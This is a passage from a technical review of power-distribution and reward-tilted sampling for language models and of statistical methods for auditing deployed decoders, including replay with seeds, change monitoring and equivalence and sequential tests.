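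The match was weaker on GPQA than on MATH500. On GPQA, best-of-N with resampling scored below Power-SMC for all three models, though ordinary best-of-N scored slightly above it. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons, for example by 71.5% to 67.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Their best-of-64 picked the most likely of 64 complete answers and did not resample along the way. Resampling may therefore matter more than the exact importance weights, at least in mathematics.

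### Training a model to match the target

Talwar and colleagues wanted to know whether the power distribution would be useful if a decoder could follow it more closely. Their method, Power-RLOO, fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward proportional to the base model's log-probability. Training starts from low-temperature decoding, so the added parameters only have to learn the lookahead factor ζ. It minimises this loss:

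L = E_q[log q(y) − alpha · log p(y)] = KL(q‖π) − log Z

For a given prompt, log Z is a constant, so if the loss falls by 5 nats, the divergence does too. But without knowing Z, nobody can tell from the loss how much divergence remains. In the two-token example with alpha = 2, low-temperature sampling has a loss of 1.139, but its divergence is only 0.030 because the lowest possible loss is 1.109.

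For a power distribution, Z is never above 1, so the loss is an upper bound on the divergence, though it will usually be loose for long answers. The loss also measures only KL(q‖π), which is a poor way to detect missing modes. Talwar and colleagues can't compute the same loss for Power-SMC because its output probabilities are intractable. The main evidence for their claim that the fine-tuned model is much closer to the target than existing samplers is therefore the likelihood comparison for one question and the particle diagnostics.

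The fine-tuned model had the best scores of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not on Phi-3.5-mini. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed into short answers. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target itself, which is plausible. Suppose the base model returns an empty answer once in a million times and otherwise chooses evenly among 10^20 full solutions. With alpha = 4, the empty answer has weight 10^(−24) and all the full solutions together have weight 10^(−60), so an exact sampler would almost always return the empty answer.

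Published samplers do not behave this way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. If the power distribution for that model also gives short answers more weight, the longer answers are further evidence that the Markov chain has not reached that distribution. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid the collapse because they fail to converge. However, the training procedure can also cause a collapse during training, and without exact samples or bounds on log Z it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the target causes.

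Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained a model to imitate power sampling, and they changed how the sampler treats length. When a candidate finishes early, they keep lowering its weight at the average rate of the unfinished candidates, so stopping early gives it no advantage. This removes some of the power distribution's own preference for short texts.

They then measured how much sharpening their model had learned by fitting its next-token probabilities to a power of the original model's. The fitted exponent was between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on one training setting, although the sampler's alpha was 4. Ordinary distillation gave 1.14. Their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using one low-temperature sample per problem, still scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 than the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates. The standard error of such differences was about 2.9 points, so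 the two may be equally accurate.

### Samplers that mix faster

Other researchers accept that the original Markov chain moves too slowly and try to speed it up. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute the slowness to the way the chain chooses where to cut the text, which is uniformly at random. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain, so they concentrate the revisions there.

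Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also favour cuts where uncertainty about the next token suddenly increases, and they adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target the same. They analyse an idealised text whose only uncertainty is at k decision points, where all the options are about equally good. Their chain needs a number of steps proportional to k, while a chain with uniform cuts needs a number at least proportional to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision.

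In the paper's experiments, the new chain scored higher than the uniform one in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain on MATH500 ranged from 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The new chain also beat best-of-N with a similar number of generated tokens in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also provide better evidence of non-convergence than the single-question comparison. They plotted the base-model likelihoods of answers to all of MATH500 over eight runs, and their chain's answers were more likely than the uniform chain's. Both chains have the same target and took the same number of steps. If both had converged, their likelihoods would have had the same distribution, so at least one had not. The slower uniform chain probably had not, but this comparison can't show whether the faster one had.

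### Constrained decoding

Researchers have measured distance from the target more directly in grammar-constrained decoding, where the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on satisfying the grammar. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for the SQLite database program. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples satisfied their grammar.

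With masking, the measured KL divergence from this target did not fall as the researchers drew more samples. They therefore used masking only to propose revisions, then accepted or rejected them by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The divergence then fell as the chain took more steps. After ten steps on a set of smaller benchmark problems, it was lower than with masking alone by a factor of 2.1 when the chain cut the text at random, 2.4 when it favoured uncertain positions, and 5.1 when it rewrote the whole text each time.

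These figures include an unknown constant, as the fine-tuning loss does. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the divergence from the unconstrained model, which exceeds the divergence from the target by −log C, where C is the probability that the unconstrained model produces a valid output. For the SQLite grammar, the constant is about 5.5 nats, judging by 2 valid samples in 500, but with so few valid samples it could plausibly be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.6. The constant doesn't affect which method is closer to the target, but subtracting it would make the improvement factors larger, since it is never negative.

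A more serious limitation is that they estimate each output's probability from its frequency in about 100 runs. If every output is different, each gets an estimated probability of 1/100, and the measured divergence depends only on the outputs' average log-probability under the base model. A decoder that returned the 100 most likely valid files would score better than an exact sampler. This matters little for short expressions that recur, but for long test files the measure can't fully distinguish accurate sampling from a search for high-probability outputs.

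### Does closeness to the target predict usefulness?

For any score between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of correct answers, a decoder's average differs from the target's by at most the total variation distance between them. Emara and colleagues use a bound of this kind to justify approximate sampling from a large model. Their target's accuracy is known, so staying close to it is clearly worthwhile, but the power distribution's accuracy is unknown because nobody can sample from it exactly on realistic problems. The bound also doesn't rule out a decoder far from the target doing better.

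Some results suggest that sampling closer to the target distribution improves accuracy. Accuracy rose when Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu improved the chain's mixing and when Ji and colleagues corrected their estimates for bias. In Karan and Du's experiments, taking two Metropolis-Hastings steps per block instead of none added three to four points, and going from two to ten added at most another three to four. But each of these changes could also make a sampler better at finding likely texts, and that could be what raises accuracy. Beyond ten steps accuracy hardly changed, although Talwar and colleagues' chains were still stuck after 400.

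Other results show little or no benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for standard sampling and 13.33% for always choosing the most likely token. Over the whole test, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

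The constrained-decoding experiments support both sides. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used 100 outputs from each method as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running variations of its inputs. After an hour, inputs from masking had exercised 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code, and inputs from the best Markov chain 33.7%. With only two steps per chain, coverage was about the same as with masking. Among the three kinds of chain, however, the ones with the lowest divergence had the lowest coverage, though the differences were small. A fuzzer needs inputs that exercise different parts of the code, and the target distribution does not specifically favour these.

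Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues left rejection sampling out of the comparison because it would have taken more than 10,000 draws. At an acceptance rate of 0.4%, getting 100 exact samples this way would take about 25,000 draws. Running the fuzzer on those samples would show what coverage a perfect sampler achieves, and therefore how useful the target itself is for this task.

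## How can an auditor know the deployed system was tested?

The researchers who checked the power-distribution samplers could run the code themselves. A customer of a commercial service sees only the output of the provider's servers, which may not always run the procedure the provider describes. A provider might draw fewer candidates at busy times, switch to another reward model, or return a stored answer when a prompt repeats.

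Suppose a provider runs soft best-of-16 in the two-token example but drops to four candidates at busy times, when a third of requests arrive. The distance from the target is 0.029 at quiet times, 0.166 at busy times and 0.075 over all requests. An auditor who sends every query at quiet times would miss most of the error. A different problem arises if the service stores one exact sample per prompt and returns it to everyone. Each customer gets a response from the target distribution, but an auditor who asks for 50 responses to one prompt gets 50 copies of the same text.

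A service can also change by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### Why should audit prompts resemble ordinary traffic?

A provider that can recognise an audit can use the announced decoder for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else. Cai and colleagues point out that this threatens any test built on fixed, publicly known prompts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the worst case, in which the platform receives all the audit queries at once and recognises every one.

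A provider can recognise some of the earlier tests more easily than others. Fifty requests with the same prompt stand out, and so do infilling tasks if customers rarely send them. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues avoids such repetition and works on prompts like those of real users. An auditor should also spread requests over time to include busy periods. Ordinary prompts are better even when the provider is honest, because the provider's claim usually covers ordinary use.

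Realistic prompts don't help much if the provider substitutes a cheaper system at random for a small share of requests. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, an MMD test had almost no power when 20% of the responses came from an 8-bit copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much traffic goes to a substitute, but the auditor needs to have samples from that substitute already.

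An auditor can also compare the answers it receives with those ordinary users receive, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes for systems that classify people. For those systems, a single inconsistency reveals manipulation if the second source is perfect. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even without manipulation, so the auditor would need a two-sample test. This test doesn't require exact samples from the claimed policy, because both samples come from the service. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) instead uses cryptography to hide the auditor's queries from the provider.

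### Why is exact replay difficult?

With more cooperation from the provider, an auditor can check individual responses by regenerating them. A decoder's random choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. An auditor with the seed, the prompt and the model should therefore be able to reproduce the response.

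In practice the regenerated text often differs, because computers round after each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that servers process many requests together and change the order of additions to suit the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce different numbers depending on how busy the service is.

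The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The paper reports tests on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, in which the models always chose the most likely token. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared.

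One changed token can alter everything after it. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token responses to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in varying batches. The two versions of a response often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. An auditor who required whole responses to match would reject many that were generated as claimed.

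### Replay with a tolerance for rounding

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this problem by checking each token separately, given the delivered text before it. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, the sampling settings and a seed.
2. For each position, the provider adds seeded random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to the model's score for every possible token. It picks the token with the highest total. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, this rule gives each token the correct probability.
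3. The auditor runs the prompt and the delivered response through a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position in one pass.
4. The auditor regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token should have won at each position.
5. The auditor subtracts the delivered token's total from the winner's total. The result is zero if they are the same token, and a cap limits the effect of extreme values.
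6. The auditor averages these results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

For example, after an opening a in the two-token example, the base model's log-probabilities are −0.105 for a and −2.303 for b. If the noise is 0.2 for a and 2.4 for b, the totals are 0.095 and 0.097, so the provider should deliver b. If it delivers a, the gap is only about 0.003, which rounding could explain. If the noise for b is instead 1.0, a's total is higher by 1.40, and rounding could not plausibly explain delivering b.

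Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the auditor's. The next table shows how well the average distinguished faulty from honest batches for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a faulty batch scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
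|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. The small temperature error was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several hardware setups, which widened the tolerance. When the auditor's setup matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error.

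Replay is also harder to evade than a comparison of averages. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its responses had the same average log-probability as the original's. A test on that average did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

The provider must not be free to choose the seed after seeing the response. Suppose a provider claims to sample from the base model in the two-token example, but tries four seeds and delivers the response with the highest reward. Every delivered response would pass replay, yet 76% would end in b, compared with 30% under the base model. The auditor should therefore supply the seed or make the provider commit to it in advance.

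### What does DiFR leave out?

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the sampling code and control of the seed. Sampling at temperature zero adds no noise, so an auditor can check any service that runs an open model without controlling the seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were consistent with the near-16-bit model it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit model. The other three providers diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could pass this check by running the advertised model only at temperature zero.

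For closed models, outsiders would need another guarantee. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted hardware that certifies which program it ran. Cryptographic proofs could give a stronger guarantee, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The experiments cover only sampling from a single model, not speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the provider could record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement, or an extra token added after the larger model accepted every draft. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), another verification system, excludes standard speculative decoding and requires a modified version whose choices an auditor can recompute.

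### Can servers produce identical results?

An auditor would not need to allow for numerical differences if the provider's calculations were exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). SGLang's developers later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

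Making output repeatable can still slow generation substantially in some conditions. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed SGLang's deterministic mode, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed. For requests that need repeatable output, it then rechecks recent tokens with a fixed order of additions and goes back if a token differs. More recently, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported repeatable output across batches with only 4% to 17% more time per token than standard settings.

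Output that is repeatable across batches can still vary when other conditions change. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang gave mismatched results in tests that also varied conditions such as the reuse of stored prefixes. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs matched exactly on one type of GPU, but results differed slightly between two types. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore needs the same hardware and software as the provider, as well as the provider's seed.

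### Replaying best-of-N and particle decoders

There appears to be no published method for replaying best-of-N or particle decoders, but the same approach should work if the provider records enough. For best-of-N, the record would need:

- the seed for the request, and a fixed rule for deriving each candidate's seed from it;
- every candidate, including the rejected ones;
- the reward model's version and each candidate's score;
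- the random number that breaks ties or, in soft best-of-N, makes the selection;
- the candidate that the decoder returned.

The auditor would check each candidate token by token, score it again and repeat the selection. Without the rejected candidates, the auditor couldn't tell whether the provider drew 16 or only four. The rule for seeds prevents the provider from drawing 64 candidates and recording the 16 that best suit it. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a compact formula, for another kind of decoder, that generates each random number from the request's seed and the token's position. Adding the candidate's number to the formula would let one seed cover the whole request.

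The selection step needs a tolerance too. Soft best-of-N can pick the candidate with the highest sum of r/beta and Gumbel noise, so the auditor can score the selection the same way as a token. But dividing by beta magnifies rounding errors in the reward. With beta = 0.05, a reward error of 0.01 shifts the sum by 0.2.

A particle decoder makes selections throughout the response, so its record must also include every particle's weights, when the decoder resampled, and each particle's parent after resampling. With 64 particles, the record of a 250-token response would contain 16,000 tokens and their weights. The auditor should check each resampling step from the recorded particles instead of rerunning the whole process, because one different choice in a rerun would change all the later text.

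An auditor can replay a random sample of responses instead of all of them. If a provider departs from its claimed policy on 5% of requests, a random sample of 59 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider should commit to its records before learning which ones the auditor will check.

### What does a matching replay prove?

A matching replay is evidence that the provider ran the stated procedure on that request, but it doesn't show that the procedure samples from the target policy. In the two-token example, the decoder that applies guidance only at the last token would pass every replay, although its distance from the target is 0.235. Best-of-N with a badly chosen N would also pass.

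Replay is still valuable because it lets the auditor do the statistical work outside the deployed service. The auditor can run the stated procedure on private hardware as many times as necessary and measure how close it comes to the target. Replaying a random sample of live requests then shows whether those measurements apply to the service.

### Monitoring for changes

An audit may be out of date as soon as the provider updates its system, and repeating a full audit every hour would cost too much. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a much cheaper check for services that return log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these values vary between requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods with a permutation test.

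On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

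The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied at temperature zero, so even a small change to the model can make it output the same one every time. With five such prompts and three responses to each, the method had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

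Both methods compare a service with its own past behavior, so they can't show that it was correct to begin with. They are also better at detecting a new base model than a new decoder. Changing beta or the number of candidates usually doesn't change the returned log-probabilities, and a one-token response gives a reward model little to score.

An auditor could monitor the decoder by tracking the average reward of full responses. In the two-token example, the auditor would need about 170 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16 candidates to four.

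### Has anyone audited a service against a reward-tilted target?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an audit of a commercial service against a reward-tilted target. Published audits mostly check which model a service runs. For example, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 endpoints with factual questions near the limits of each model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. Seven were inconsistent with the models they advertised.

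In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), the closest work on rewards, Bou, Patel and colleagues infer which reward functions could explain a model's behaviour. An auditor of a reward-tilted service would instead start from the announced reward. Bou and colleagues applied their method to a language model trained to avoid toxic text and another trained on preferences for helpful answers, but not to a commercial service.

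## What follows when a test does not reject?

When a test of a deployed decoder doesn't reject, the decoder may be accurate, or the sample may be too small to reveal its error. In the two-token example, soft best-of-16 returns a text ending in b 76.5% of the time instead of 79.4%. With 50 responses, a two-sided test of this proportion at the 5% level rejects less than 10% of the time. With 10,000 responses, it rejects almost every time.

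Low power is a problem when testing language models. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) used a permutation test to look for changes in output after altering the conditions. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected 2% to 23% of the changes that should have mattered, depending on the model. When a test has so little power, a non-rejection is almost no evidence that the claim being tested is accurate.

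Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that all models are wrong to some degree, so a test of exact equality will reject any of them given enough responses. If a provider claims only to approximate the target, the test should instead be whether the distance from the target is below a stated tolerance.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is that the distance between the decoder's distribution and the claimed policy is at least as large as the tolerance. Rejecting it is evidence that the decoder is within the tolerance, and the 5% level now limits the chance of approving a decoder that isn't. A small sample makes approval harder instead of easier.

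The simplest version, for a single proportion, uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the decoder's proportion is too high by at least the tolerance m, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is too low by at least m. The auditor approves the decoder only if both tests reject, which happens when a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this method to claims that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. Of 16 published claims, none had stated a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh plans sample sizes with the formula

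n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · sd/m)²

where sd is the standard deviation of one observation. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the sample. Singh gives the power as 80% when the true difference is zero, but it is actually about 60%, because each of the two tests fails 20% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power and requires 39% more observations.

If the true difference isn't zero, the auditor has to distinguish it from the tolerance m, so m minus the difference replaces m in the formula. Soft best-of-16 differs from the target by 0.029 on texts ending in b. Approving it with 80% power takes about 220 responses at a tolerance of 0.10, 2,450 at 0.05 and nearly 700,000 at 0.03. With a tolerance below 0.029, more data makes approval less likely.

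### Equivalence tests with KSD and MMD

Liu and Gandy extend this approach from single proportions to whole distributions. They measure distance with KSD when the auditor has target weights, or with MMD when the auditor has exact target samples. They also offer two ways to set the threshold.

The first test treats the estimate of KSD² as normally distributed and approves the decoder if the estimate is far enough below θ², where θ is the tolerance. This approximation fails when the true distance is near zero, because the estimate then follows a different distribution.

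The second uses a bootstrap and the triangle inequality. The true KSD is at most the measured KSD plus a term for sampling noise. A bootstrap with random counts estimates a value γ that this noise exceeds only 5% of the time, and the auditor approves the decoder if

measured KSD + γ < θ

The MMD version adds noise terms for both samples, which makes it more cautious.

Liu and Gandy repeated each experiment 100 times. With samples from a normal distribution whose mean was slightly wrong, the normal approximation approved too many distributions at the edge of the tolerance, especially when the tolerance was small. The bootstrap controlled this error but had less power. With 500 samples from a 50-dimensional model whose normalising constant is intractable, the bootstrap approved a perfect sampler slightly more than 80% of the time, as planned. In a third experiment, which mixed images of the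 digit 3 into images of the digit 1, again only the normal approximation approved too often.

None of these experiments used text, and the KSD tests relied on gradients. The triangle inequality also holds for a KSD based on edits, so the bootstrap version should work there too, but it would need testing on real responses.

### How large should the tolerance be?

A tolerance in KSD has no direct meaning for users. Suppose the auditor in the two-token example edits only last tokens and uses the kernel that counts matching positions. Soft best-of-4 is at total variation distance 0.166 from the target and has a KSD of 0.190. The decoder that applies guidance only at the last token is further from the target, at 0.235, but its KSD is zero. If the auditor edits only first tokens instead, soft best-of-4 has a KSD of zero and the guided decoder has a KSD of 0.27. In the earlier example, the decoder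 that refuses 80% of the time instead of 50% had a KSD² below 10^−12, so it would pass an equivalence test with almost any practical tolerance.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing θ to give the test a desired power. For 80% power to approve a perfect decoder, θ is the sum of the 95% and 80% quantiles of the sampling noise, which is about 1.67/√n with last-token edits in the two-token example. An auditor with 50 responses would get a tolerance of 0.236, large enough to include soft best-of-4, while one with 500 would get 0.075. Because this method would let auditors accept more error when they collect less data, it is safer to choose θ first and use the same calculation to find the sample size, which is about 1,100 responses for θ = 0.05.

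Total variation distance is easier to interpret because it limits how much the probability of any event can change. But the limit is absolute, not relative to how likely the event is. If the target gives dangerous instructions 0.1% of the time, a decoder within 0.03 of it could give them 3.1% of the time. The auditor should therefore set separate limits for rare, serious harms. To show with 95% confidence that such a response occurs less than 0.2% of the time, the auditor needs to sample about 1,500 responses and find none.

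Text samples alone can't certify a total variation tolerance over all long responses. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculate how much tolerance a test can allow before it needs more samples than a test of exact equality. For 50 tokens with two plausible choices each, that tolerance is about 3 × 10^−8, far less than the distance Price and colleagues measured between two programs running the same model. An auditor can use text to certify a list of chosen events, but needs probabilities or internal records to certify the overall distance, as in the numerical bounds.

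### Testing continuously

An auditor who monitors a service can't just keep repeating an ordinary test. With independent hourly tests at the 5% level, a correct decoder has a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm each day. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a fixed-sample test applied indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

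Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before seeing each response. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check their wealth after every response and reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20.

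Suppose the auditor in the two-token example multiplies wealth by 1.81 when a text ends in a and by 0.79 when it ends in b. Under the target, the average multiplier is 1. If the service draws only four candidates, wealth reaches 20 after about 40 responses on average.

*Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2024) uses KSD to choose the bets. Each payoff is the average of the Stein kernel h between the new observation and all earlier ones, divided by a bound that keeps wealth from becoming negative. The size of each bet depends on how earlier bets turned out. In an experiment with small errors in the mean of a normal distribution, an ordinary KSD test rejected less than half the time with 20 observations and every time with 400. The sequential test had fairly high power by 150 observations and always rejected eventually, without a sample size fixed in advance.

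This test is for continuous data. On text, the bound on h could be a problem because h sums over pairs of edits. With 8,000 edits per response and a kernel between 0 and 1, the worst case is 128 million, and dividing by that would make most payoffs tiny. The test's null hypothesis is also exact equality, so it would eventually reject soft best-of-16 if its edits and kernel can detect the error.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build a tolerance into a sequential test. They send each prompt to a baseline model and the current model, score both responses for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and multiply wealth by

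(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to tell the models apart, and ε is the tolerated distance. Dividing by exp(ε) ensures that the bets gain on average only if the distance exceeds ε.

With the tolerance ε set to 0, the test detected almost 80% of the fine-tuned models closest to the original, using up to 2,000 samples, and false positives stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues then set ε to 0.0038, the distance between two copies of Llama3-8B with different sampling settings, and the test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on other tasks. For translation quality, they set ε to 0.0072, the effect of adding examples to the prompt, and the test almost always detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 samples.

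Basing the tolerance on a familiar change is useful, but an auditor of a decoder shouldn't base it on a change in sampling settings, because that may be the fault the auditor is trying to detect. The test can also miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only rare prompts trigger. Its null hypothesis is that the distance is within the tolerance, so failing to reject it doesn't show that the service is within the tolerance.

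In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) run two opposing sequential tests, one that can establish a failure and one that can establish a pass. An audit that establishes neither is inconclusive. They sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 observations. A pass shows only that this auditor's search strategy did not find a problem, and they warn against broader claims when the strategy is weak.

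### Many prompts and test quantities

If an auditor tests 1,000 prompts separately at the 5% level, a correct decoder will fail on about 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here. Keeping 80% power in one-sided tests then takes about 3.6 times as many responses per prompt.

Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, reduce the cost by repeating a test only when the evidence is ambiguous. They multiply the smallest p-value by the number of test quantities and compare the result with two thresholds. For an overall false-positive rate of 1% and up to three rounds, the rules are:

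| Round | Fail if the adjusted p-value is at most | Pass if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

When a result falls between the thresholds, the auditor draws a new and usually larger sample. A correct decoder passes in the first round at least 85% of the time, so most of the computation goes to suspicious cases.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing if the auditor approves the decoder only when every quantity is within its tolerance. A decoder that is outside the tolerance on one quantity has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring the decoder to pass every test lowers the overall power. With ten independent quantities and 80% power for each, a good decoder passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the power for each to 98% increases this to about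 82%.

### Planted faults

The most direct way to find out what a non-rejection means is to run the same tests on decoders with known errors. Gandy and Scott used faulty samplers this way to compare their tests with older ones. An auditor can build a private copy of the claimed decoder, introduce one fault at a time, and count how often each test rejects. If a test rejects in all of 59 trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that its power against that fault is above 95%.

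Random changes to the code make poor planted faults. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) applied 161 standard kinds of code change to programs that define probability models. Most changes crashed the program, and the rest rarely affected the resulting distribution. Changes to parameter values were the most effective. For a decoder, this suggests planting a wrong beta or a smaller number of candidates. The auditor should also plant faults that can't be detected from the average reward, such as dropping one type of response. Power against planted faults is still only weak evidence that the test would detect faults nobody thought to plant.

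### An audit plan for soft best-of-16

Suppose a provider says that its service runs soft best-of-16 and that its outputs are within total variation distance 0.10 of the reward-tilted target. The auditor has copies of the base model and reward model but sees only the text the service delivers. The numbers below are for the two-token example, where power can be calculated precisely enough for planning.

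The auditor can split the claim into two parts, that the service follows its stated procedure and that the procedure is close to the target. Running soft best-of-16 privately gives the auditor exact samples from the procedure without rejection sampling. The distance from the service to the target is at most the distance from the service to the procedure plus the distance from the procedure to the target. The second distance takes up 0.029 of the tolerance, which leaves about 0.07 for errors in the service.

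For text, the auditor has to estimate the procedure's share. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward falls short of the target's by a fraction of at most M/(M + N). Here N is the number of candidates, and M + 1 is the reciprocal of the acceptance rate for rejection sampling that uses 1 as the upper limit on reward. In the two-token example, this bound is 9.3% and the true shortfall is 3.6%. With 16 candidates and an acceptance rate of one in 10,000, the bound is 99.8%, which guarantees almost nothing. The paper also states that the total variation distance can't shrink faster than 1/√N, but in the two-token example it shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the auditor should measure the distance instead of relying on that rate.

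The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Write down the prompts, test quantities, tolerances, error rates and stopping rule before collecting any responses.
2. Measure the procedure's distance from the target privately. If it exceeds 0.10, the claim fails whatever the service does.
3. Run the planned tests on planted faults and choose the sample size, here 600.
4. Collect the responses at busy and quiet times, using prompts like those of ordinary customers.
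5. Look for responses that the procedure could never produce. After ruling out software differences, a single one is enough to reject the claim that the service runs it.
6. Test whether any event's probability differs from the procedure's by more than 0.07, with a Bonferroni correction. If so, the service fails.
7. Test whether every event's probability is within 0.07. If so, the service passes.
8. If neither test rejects, report the result as inconclusive. Collect more responses only if the stopping rule allows it.
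9. If the provider keeps suitable records, replay a random sample of requests.

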